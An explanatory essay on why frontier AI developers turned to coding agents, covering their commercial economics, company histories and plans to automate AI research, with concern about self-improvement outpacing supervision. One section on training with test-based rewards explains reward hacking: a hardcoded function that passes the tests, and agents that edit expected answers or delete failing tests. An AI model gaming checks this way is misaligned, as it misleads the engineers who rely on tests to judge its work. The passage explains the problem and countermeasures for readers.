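# Why frontier AI developers concentrate on coding agents, and the concern that this speeds up AI research

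## Coding agents and the turn toward them, 2024 to 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests computer code over many steps toward a goal, with little human input between steps. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made such agents a main line of business and research. All three are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. They focus on coding agents because businesses pay for software work and because an AI system that can program can also help build the next AI system. Critics largely agree that coding agents help in this way, and they object because they think it shortens the path to AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

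Much of the dispute is about questions that evidence can at least partly answer, such as how far programming skill carries over to research and how much AI research has sped up. To follow it, readers need to know what these agents do, where they fit into model development, and what the three companies changed.

### From a bug report to a finished change

A new engineer might get a small job in the first month, such as fixing a web application whose export button does nothing when the file name contains an accented letter. With a coding agent, an engineer can paste in the customer's complaint and turn to something else.

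The agent consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model. The model can only produce text. When that text includes a command, such as one to search the code for the word "export", the harness runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model opens two files from the search results and finds a function that strips unusual characters from file names and sometimes leaves the name empty. It writes a short test that tries to export a file called "résumé", and the test fails, reproducing the customer's problem. It edits the function and the new test passes, but two older tests now fail because another part of the application relied on the old behavior. The model reads those tests, narrows its edit and runs the whole set again. Once everything passes, it submits a pull request, which contains the change and a short description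 for a person to review.

With earlier tools, the programmer moves information between the model and the computer, so the work goes only as fast as the programmer does. Autocomplete suggests the next line or few lines as the programmer types. A chatbot can write the whole corrected function, but the programmer has to find the right file, paste the code in, run it, and copy the error message back into the chat. A coding agent does these steps itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company's own work has changed, places the chatbot stage between 2023 and 2025 and the arrival of agents that edit whole files in 2025. By 2026, Anthropic's agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents.

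How long a model can stay on task largely determines which kind of tool makes sense. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology publication Every, interviewed six people who built OpenAI's agent. He said afterward that a model that can finish a line suits autocomplete, one that can think for thirty seconds suits a question box beside the code, and one that can work for an hour needs a different product. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 summarized those interviews in *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which is also the source for much of OpenAI's side of the history below.

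### Where an agent enters the making of AI

AI research and development, the work of making better models, has three parts. Engineering means writing the code that trains a model, building the systems that spread training over thousands of chips, and monitoring training runs. Running experiments means changing the training code to try an idea, launching a small run and comparing the results. Setting direction means choosing which problems to work on, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. Researchers often call the judgment behind these choices "research taste".

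Anthropic distinguishes engineering from research as a whole. Dividing research itself into carrying out experiments and choosing goals is more useful here, because agents are much better at the first than the second. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing the goal.

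Coding agents can help with the engineering in AI research because it is software work. Running experiments is similar work, because an AI experiment is itself a program. It mainly uses compute, the processing power of specialized chips, whereas a biology experiment needs cells and weeks of waiting. An agent that can edit a training script, start it and read the log file has most of what it needs to run an AI experiment.

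This opens a feedback loop, which in outline goes as follows:

1. A developer trains a model that is good at programming.
2. The developer's own staff use that model, as a coding agent, to write training code and run experiments.
3. The extra work yields better methods, so a better model arrives sooner than it otherwise would.
4. The new model is a stronger coding agent and takes on a larger share of the work, which returns the process to step 2.

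In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the better one could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2023 OpenAI included this possibility in its safety policy, warning of a system whose improvements to itself make it "more capable of more improvements", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

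Unlike Good's argument, which began with a machine already better than humans at everything, the loop above can start while people still do most of the work. It may then speed up, settle at a modest gain or stall, depending on how much each round adds to the next, so the four steps do not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

People on both sides of the debate sometimes conflate several similar terms for parts of this process. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. "Full" RSI needs no human work, and this is what Anthropic means when it writes that the world is "not there yet". Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. Research acceleration is the increase in the pace of AI progress that comes from AI doing part of the research and development.

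Uplift for engineers is usually larger than the acceleration of the whole project. Suppose, hypothetically, that engineering takes half the time needed to produce a new model, that agents make engineers four times as fast, and that nothing else changes. Engineering then takes 0.125 of the original schedule instead of 0.5, the other work still takes 0.5, and the whole project takes 0.625 of its original time. An uplift of four for the engineers therefore produces an acceleration of 1.6 for the project. A high figure for one is, by itself, little evidence of the size of the other.

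### Two yardsticks

Most claims about the progress of coding agents rely on one of two measures. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the issue, much as in the export-button story above. The scorers then run tests that the model has not seen. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

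According to Anthropic, models went from scores in the low single digits to saturating the benchmark in two years. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones. This was a real advance, but on tasks where somebody else has already noticed and described the problem and a set of tests defines success.

The other measure, the time horizon, has no fixed ceiling of that sort. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then has each model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

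P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half. A model's time horizon is therefore the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Researchers can also compute a horizon for 80 percent success, which is always shorter.

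In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic gives figures of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. This last eightfold rise amounts to three doublings in twelve months, consistent with Anthropic's statement that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. That was near the limit of what its tasks could measure, so this measure, too, was becoming inadequate without longer tasks.

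These hours describe how long the work takes a person, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time. Half the model's attempts at tasks of that length still fail. Much of an engineer's work also comes without a clear specification or an automatic check, so a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can do half of everything an engineer does in a day and a half.

### Anthropic: a narrow range from early on

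Anthropic's turn toward coding agents is the hardest to pin to a date, because the company had less other work to move away from. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version that October, and both were popular with programmers. The October model solved 49 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark that human reviewers had checked for fairness, up from 33 percent for the June version. It also had an experimental ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. Most people then still used these models through a chat window or inside another company's code editor.

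That changed with Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, on the user's own machine and with the user's files and tools, and the user can interrupt it at any time. Developers adopted it quickly. 机器之心 recounts that by the summer of 2025 the staff at Every had stopped working alongside the model and were handing whole tasks to Claude Code, then walking away until it returned a finished feature. Shipper was embarrassed to admit to an OpenAI product manager that the staff hardly looked at the code any more.

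The same change happened inside Anthropic. Before the preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its main codebase. By May 2026, the share was above 80 percent. This is strong evidence of where the company used its tools, but not of how the pace of research changed, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

In early 2026 Anthropic extended the product beyond programming by launching Cowork, which uses the same underlying technology as Claude Code to organize files and draft documents for people who do not write software. The company's range otherwise stayed narrow, and it had no video application or shopping service to abandon in a change of course. The clearest evidence that Anthropic's choice mattered is how its two larger rivals responded.

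### OpenAI: from many products to one

OpenAI's first commercial product, in 2020, was a service for developers. In 2021 it released Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on code, which powered the original GitHub Copilot autocomplete tool. ChatGPT's enormous success in late 2022 then drew the company toward consumers. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* recounts this history.

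OpenAI returned to programming through its reasoning models. In September 2024 it previewed o1, which it had trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Code suited such a model because running it shows within seconds whether an attempt worked. By the end of that year coding was a company-level goal and several teams were pursuing it, but they disagreed about whether an agent should run in the terminal, in the code editor or on its own computer in the cloud.

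One of these efforts began in December 2024, when Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer who had spent most of a career building tools for AI researchers, started work on an agent to help OpenAI write its research infrastructure faster. The team trained it on the company's own code, and OpenAI's researchers used it daily. Sottiaux later said that nobody had decided to create a separate line of coding models. The project began as a way for researchers to speed up their own work. They ran experiments with the models, built better models, and used those for better experiments. By 机器之心's account, OpenAI's best-known coding product grew partly out of this feedback loop, which was running inside the company before it had a coding product to sell.

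The teams gradually merged, and on May 16, 2025 they launched a new Codex, built in about seven weeks. A user described a task in ChatGPT, and the agent edited and tested the code on an isolated machine in the cloud before offering a pull request. *OpenAI Codex Team*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two of Codex's makers, describes the agent working alone for up to 30 minutes. OpenAI's staff liked it, but outside developers mostly did not, because they had to spend hours recreating their own setup in the cloud and could not correct the agent partway through a task. In July, OpenAI's reported $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, fell through.

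Sottiaux took over the team and moved the agent onto users' own computers, rewriting its core so that it could run in a terminal, an editor or a desktop application. Another group worked on the model. OpenAI's systems did well in programming contests but had little exposure to messy, real codebases, so the group sat with programmers, noted where the model went wrong and turned the failures into training tasks. By October 2025, use of the Codex extensions for code editors had grown more than tenfold. The team then built a desktop application without a code editor, so users had to ask the agent to change even a single line.

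Until March 2026, coding was one of many priorities at OpenAI. The company was also running Sora, a video generator with a social feed, and a web browser called Atlas, and it had plans for shopping, health and hardware. When Chief Executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, he wanted to improve ChatGPT in response to Google's latest Gemini model. The emphasis moved to code in March, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report of the meeting, Simo also called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", and Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were already drawing up a list of work to cut.

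On March 24 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, six months after the app reached the top of Apple's App Store. It also dropped its plan to move video generation into ChatGPT, which had still been in place around the time of Simo's speech, and scaled back its shopping plans the same day. It later shelved an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and halted OpenAI for Science, its program for applying AI to scientific research. Then in May it merged ChatGPT, Codex and the developer service into a single product organization under its president, Greg Brockman, as The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* describes. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, took charge of the core product for consumers, businesses and developers.

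Not all of this is evidence of a preference for coding. OpenAI might well have shut down Sora even without any rival in coding, since it used a great deal of compute, earned little, and drew complaints over deepfakes and the likenesses of dead celebrities. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* points out that closing it also removed a whole category of legal risk before a planned stock market listing. The merger is harder to explain without a preference for coding. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users when it took place, and Codex had a little over 5 million a few weeks later. OpenAI put the leader of the smaller product in charge of both, whereas a company that was only consolidating its products would normally fold the smaller one into the larger and leave the larger one's managers in charge.

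OpenAI also turned its software toward agents. In June, *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) described a plan to rebuild ChatGPT around agents that carry out long tasks and to add new coding tools. In July, the Codex desktop application became the new ChatGPT desktop application. On a Mac, it still identifies itself to the operating system as Codex.

### Google: early research, late priority

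In May 2025, before Google had a coding strategy, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a heavily used calculation in Gemini's own training by 23 percent, which cut training time by about 1 percent. This is a small but measured example of AI speeding up AI development. However, AlphaEvolve needs a way to score results automatically, which a programmer with a vague bug report and an old codebase seldom has.

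Google had several tools for that sort of work, but none was clearly the main one. In mid-2025 it publicly released Jules, an agent that works on tasks in the background, and Gemini CLI, a terminal tool similar to Claude Code. After OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed that July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its staff. In November it released Antigravity, a full code editor built around agents. Members of the Codex team had just committed to a product without an editor, and when they saw Antigravity they wondered whether they had made a serious mistake.

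One DeepMind engineer told Fortune that the company had failed to prioritize coding in the summer of 2025, when it was focused on protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Three DeepMind engineers blamed that neglect for repeated delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). They spoke anonymously and during a bitter period at the laboratory, so their account may partly reflect hindsight or resentment. But a Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

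In April 2026, Google DeepMind assembled what the press called a strike team to improve Gemini's programming ability. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, led the team. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved. The team worked on long tasks such as writing new software, which require a model to read many files and work out what the user wants. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* gives two motives for the effort: Google's researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better, and Brin told staff that stronger coding was a step toward AI that improves itself.

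Google was relying more on models that it had trained on its own internal code and could not release to outsiders. These models are valuable because they make Google's engineers faster, which helps them improve the next public model. The company also ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, its internal coding tool. By then, AI was writing about half of Google's code, according to February figures cited in Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026).

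That same April, Google was also trying to combine some of its scattered coding projects, according to Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026). A few months after the strike team's launch, Google turned it from a short-term group into a formal part of the company. Its job was to change how Google trains its models and to improve them at office tasks, such as making presentations, as well as at code. The Information, which broke the news, described the aim as catching up with Anthropic. In June, Jonas Adler, who had worked on Google's coding effort, and Alexander Pritzel, another important contributor to Gemini, were preparing to leave for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026).

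A larger upheaval followed on August 5, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that the change came after months of model delays and departures, so coding was at most one cause among several. Still, it put Kavukcuoglu, who had been closely involved in the strike team, in charge of the whole laboratory. On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to cofound Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor.

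### The three companies in late 2026

The lead in coding tools has changed more than once, and rankings go out of date within months. In April 2026, Google's researchers rated Anthropic's tools above their own. In May, Every's *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026) judged that Codex had overtaken Claude Code in functionality, "at least for now". In August, the head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents. The firm's broader index of model ability ranked Google's best released model below those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

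Google has since replaced those models. By mid-October, Schoon (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* that a Gemini 4 model was arriving in the company's coding tool. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) followed on November 10 and described Carbon as the company's strongest model, with an emphasis on long tasks. Eight days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promoted a cheaper model for "complex coding and analysis" in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Because Google is selling these models, its descriptions cannot show how good they are, but they do show which customers it now has in mind when it launches one, a year after its engineers say it was thinking mainly about search and chat. At the end of November, the company's blog published Schneider's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (2026), in which Mohan, now the head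 of Antigravity, explained the change.

OpenAI has nearly stopped separating its coding agent from its other products. Codex had just over two million weekly users in March 2026 and more than five million in June. The October figure was above 40 million, but it also counts ChatGPT for Work, which may account for most of the increase. Anthropic's Cowork and the wider brief of Google's strike team are signs of the same trend. All three companies now treat an agent that can program as the base for agents that do other office work, so it is harder than it was in 2025 to separate spending on coding from other spending.

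Other developers have also turned toward coding agents. Meta tracks how heavily its employees use AI models, much as Google does with Jetski. Cursor, a startup that makes an AI code editor, has become a substantial rival to the developers' own tools.

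## The commercial case for coding agents

Ordinary business reasons could explain most of the focus on coding agents, even at a company with no interest in automating its own research. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and run, so developers need customers who will pay far more than a consumer subscription costs. Companies already spend heavily on software development, and according to Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, they will pay for AI that helps their engineers work faster.

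### Software teams as early customers

Programmers already work at a computer, usually on tasks that somebody has written down, in a codebase that an agent can read. They can also judge the result more easily than most office workers can, because they can run it. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) attributes Claude Code's early growth to these working conditions and says that once the product was good enough, developers adopted it quickly and formed strong habits around it. 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) argues that employers can also measure the benefits of an agent working inside their production process, which makes chief information officers more willing to fund it.

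Consumer chat has many more users than coding agents but earns much less from each. Of ChatGPT's 900 million or more weekly users in February 2026, only 50 million, or 5.6 percent, paid for a consumer subscription. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Simon Willison calls $10 to $20 a month per user an OK business, but thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have found a better one in agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

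Coding agents bring in more revenue than chatbots partly because they use more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, and many business customers pay by the token. As an illustration, a chatbot question and its answer might take 1,000 tokens. A coding agent fixing a bug might take 40 steps, and at each step the model rereads the task, the relevant files and the results so far. If each step averages 30,000 tokens, the job uses 1.2 million, as many as 1,200 chatbot questions and answers. Developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but one programmer using an agent can still bring in more revenue than an office full of occasional chat users.

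Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales supplied 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. Claude Enterprise users who did not write code brought in less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

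Scarce computing power strengthens the commercial case for coding agents. A chip that is generating free videos cannot serve a paying software company at the same time, so OpenAI's turn away from Sora in March 2026 makes sense for this reason alone.

### Why programming improved early

Coding agents could meet demand because models became good at programming before they became good at most other office tasks. One main reason is that the internet holds so much public code to learn from. The other is that a computer can check whether a program works. Developers can use the result as a training signal, so a model can learn by trial and error without their paying a person to grade every attempt. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

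A small example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Leap years divide evenly by 4, except that a century year such as 1900 must also divide by 400. The developer gives the model a description of the function and four unit tests, short checks that run the function on a known input and compare its answer with the correct one:

```python
assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
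assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
assert is_leap_year(2000) == True
```

The model writes eight programs for the same request. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The training system runs each program and gives it a reward of 1 if all four tests pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose five of the programs check only whether the year divides by 4, so they wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year and get 0. The other three pass and get 1, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

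Next, the system compares each attempt with the average. In a common and simple version of the method, the score of attempt i is

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is that attempt's reward and r̄ is the average for the group. Each passing program scores 0.625 and each failing one scores −0.375. The system then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that programs with positive scores become slightly more likely and programs with negative scores slightly less likely. After a great many tasks, the model more often does the things that lead to passing tests, such as allowing for century years.

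If all eight attempts at a task get the same score, whether they all fail or all pass, the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Software provides tasks at every level of difficulty, from one-line functions to repairs that take days, and programmers have already written tests for many of them. A sales strategy has no such test, may take a year to show results, and can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

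Passing the tests is not the same as solving the task, however. Suppose that two of the three successful programs apply the leap-year rule and the third is this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

This program passes all four tests but gives the wrong answer for 2028. Its score is also 0.625, so the training system rewards the shortcut as much as the two real solutions. An agent that can edit the whole project has cruder options, such as changing the expected answer in the test file or deleting a failing test. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking.

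Developers can make it harder for a model to cheat on tests by locking the test files and running extra tests that the model never sees. For a leap-year function, they could check the results for every year across ten centuries against a trusted calendar program. A change to a large commercial application has no such reference, and its tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. So although tests help customers judge an agent's work, an engineer still has to read the change before it goes live, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

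### What an employer could pay

An employer breaks even when the price of an agent equals the value of the time it frees, after subtracting the time that people spend supervising it:

maximum price = w × (s − c)

Here w is what an hour of an engineer's time costs the employer, s is the number of hours the agent saves, and c is the number of hours the engineer spends instructing the agent and checking its work.

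In an invented example, an engineer costs $100 an hour, and a coding agent saves the engineer five hours a week, 1.5 of which go to instructing the agent and reviewing its work. The net saving is 3.5 hours a week, or 14 hours over four weeks, so the employer could pay up to $1,400 a month for the engineer to use the agent. That is 70 times the price of a $20 consumer subscription. If the engineer cost $30 an hour, the limit would be $420, which is still a lot for office software.

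The current price of the work may be much lower than either limit. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Code and Cowork can do a coding task that would take a person an hour, and cost $30, for about $0.30. This gap gives developers plenty of room to raise prices, as long as no competitor offers similar work for less.

The least certain number in the formula is s. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI made them. If the agent in the example saves two hours a week instead of five, and supervision still takes an hour and a half, the most the employer should pay falls from $1,400 a month to $200. Companies that rely on their engineers' impressions could overpay for some time before noticing, so high early spending is imperfect evidence of high value.

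### Revenue and users

Most published revenue figures for coding agents are run rates. A company calculates a run rate by scaling up its sales from a recent short period to a full year, so the figure shows the current pace of sales rather than the amount collected.

Claude Code became generally available in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in its February 2026 funding announcement that the product's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. The company's total run-rate revenue was then $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), so Claude Code accounted for about 18 percent.

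Later figures for Claude Code are less reliable. 字母榜 puts its run rate above $6 billion at the end of March, above $10 billion at the end of April and above $14 billion in June. From July it relies on estimates by TickerTrends, an outside data tracker, which show the run rate almost flat between July 6 ($14.3 billion) and July 27 ($14.4 billion), then at $15.1 billion on August 10. The 虎嗅 edition of the article, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), puts Anthropic's total at about $65 billion in late July, which would make Claude Code's share about 22 percent.

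Coding as a whole probably brings in well over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Programmers also use Claude inside other companies' code editors, and businesses build their own coding tools on it. Anthropic sells these customers access to its models, so their spending does not count as Claude Code revenue.

The company's total sales figures are more reliable, because they come from its securities filings. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of the same quarter a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a typical group of customers from a year earlier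 was now spending about nine times as much.

Most public figures for Codex are user counts. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that office workers who were not developers made up about 20 percent of users. In July the company launched ChatGPT for Work, an agent for office tasks, and began reporting a combined user count for the two products. The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the total passed eight million within days.

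| 2026 | Weekly users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | About 600,000 | Codex | 虎嗅 |
| March | More than 2 million | Codex | Quartz |
| Early June | More than 5 million | Codex, including non-developers | OpenAI |
| Mid-July | More than 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT for Work | 董 |
| August | About 20 million | OpenAI's coding and work agents | 字母榜 |
| October | More than 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT for Work | 机器之心 |

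Codex itself grew about eightfold between January and early June, before the counts took in ChatGPT for Work.

OpenAI's revenue figures are even less specific to coding. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Enterprise sales can include chat accounts and access to models as well as Codex, so coding's share is unclear. The two companies' total revenues are more informative about the commercial case. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion. It was the first quarter in which Anthropic was ahead, despite ChatGPT's huge audience.

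This evidence includes little about Google. Todd leaves Gemini out of a comparison of AI revenue because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's, and the same is true of Google's coding tools.

### Compute bills and price cuts

The revenue has not yet produced steady profits. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than half of its revenue, and made an operating loss of $693 million. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion came almost entirely from accounting changes, mainly because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes worth more.) But Lorica calculates that the amount Anthropic earned for each dollar spent on computing, including the cost of training new models, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter.

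In the third quarter, Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence against the business. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes such charges and stock-based pay, is a better sign of strain. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent.

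The larger risk is that Anthropic's costs are fixed for years but its income is not. By November it had signed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Its run rate on October 31 was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate, sales through the end of 2030 would bring in roughly $340 billion, well short of those commitments alone. Many customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

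Some customers have found their bills hard to control. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The case is extreme and secondhand, but usage-based pricing does make an agent's cost hard to predict, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill. He considers some free-to-download models just as good and calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper ones "existential".

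Prices have both risen and fallen. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model at a higher price per token, and Willison writes that both moved large customers from steep discounts to those full rates. By July they were competing for users again. Within hours of OpenAI announcing that its agents had passed seven million weekly users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50 percent. Price reductions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

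Better technology lowers prices too. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Claude Opus 5. If a customer pays 40 percent less per task, Anthropic needs about 67 percent more tasks from that customer to earn the same amount. So far customers' increased use has more than made up for the lower prices, but Claude Code's lack of growth in July suggests that only so many programmers are easy to win over. The companies can look for new users in other kinds of office work, where the average customer has so far spent much less.

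Developers can also try to stay far enough ahead that customers will pay extra for the best model. That takes rapid research, which gives them a commercial reason to use AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

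## The developers' case for automating their own research

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each said, in public or to their own staff, that they want coding agents to speed up AI research as well as earn money. OpenAI has set dates for this goal. The evidence about Google comes mostly from leaked memos. Anthropic describes automated research as already under way, and as something it both wants and fears.

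### OpenAI's two deadlines

On October 29, 2025, the day after he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered questions on a public livestream, Sam Altman restated the company's research goals in a post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *automated research*. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that "we may totally fail at this goal."

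During the livestream, someone asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead offered the goal of an automated researcher by 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). A dated goal is easier to check than AGI, but only if the company also says what would count as reaching it.

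In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, Pachocki distinguished two stages, the intern and the full researcher, by how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model. Pachocki did not expect that year's systems to handle an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment", which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) quotes Pachocki saying in March that an intern should handle tasks that would take a person "a few days". According to The Decoder, Pachocki's plan was for the 2028 system to run research projects independently.

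OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This matches what Pachocki said in March, so the company did not weaken the definition just before announcing that it had met it. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the results itself. It also reported that more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, and the definition includes tasks several times longer. Human interns also need help, and Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had told The Information in July that GPT-5.6 was already preferable to a human intern for most tasks.

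The second goal requires much more, because the system would have to choose its own questions. OpenAI now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", which is more cautious than the independent researcher it described in 2025. It also writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and that the benefits of automated research do not settle whether anyone should pursue rapid RSI. On the same day, Pachocki (2026) reported in *An Alien Mind* "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed all the way to RSI.

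### Sergey Brin's memos at Google

Outsiders know of Google's research motive mainly through press reports of leaked memos by Sergey Brin, so they can read only the sentences reporters chose to publish.

The New York Times reported the first memo, which Brin sent to the Gemini team in February 2025. *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'* (Li, 2025) relays that Brin wanted the team to become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists "by using our own A.I.", recommended a 60-hour week, and wrote that AI improving itself would lead to AGI. The last point matters most here, but it was published only in paraphrase. Fortune's account of the same memo was more modest, saying that Gemini staff could write code more efficiently with Google's own AI.

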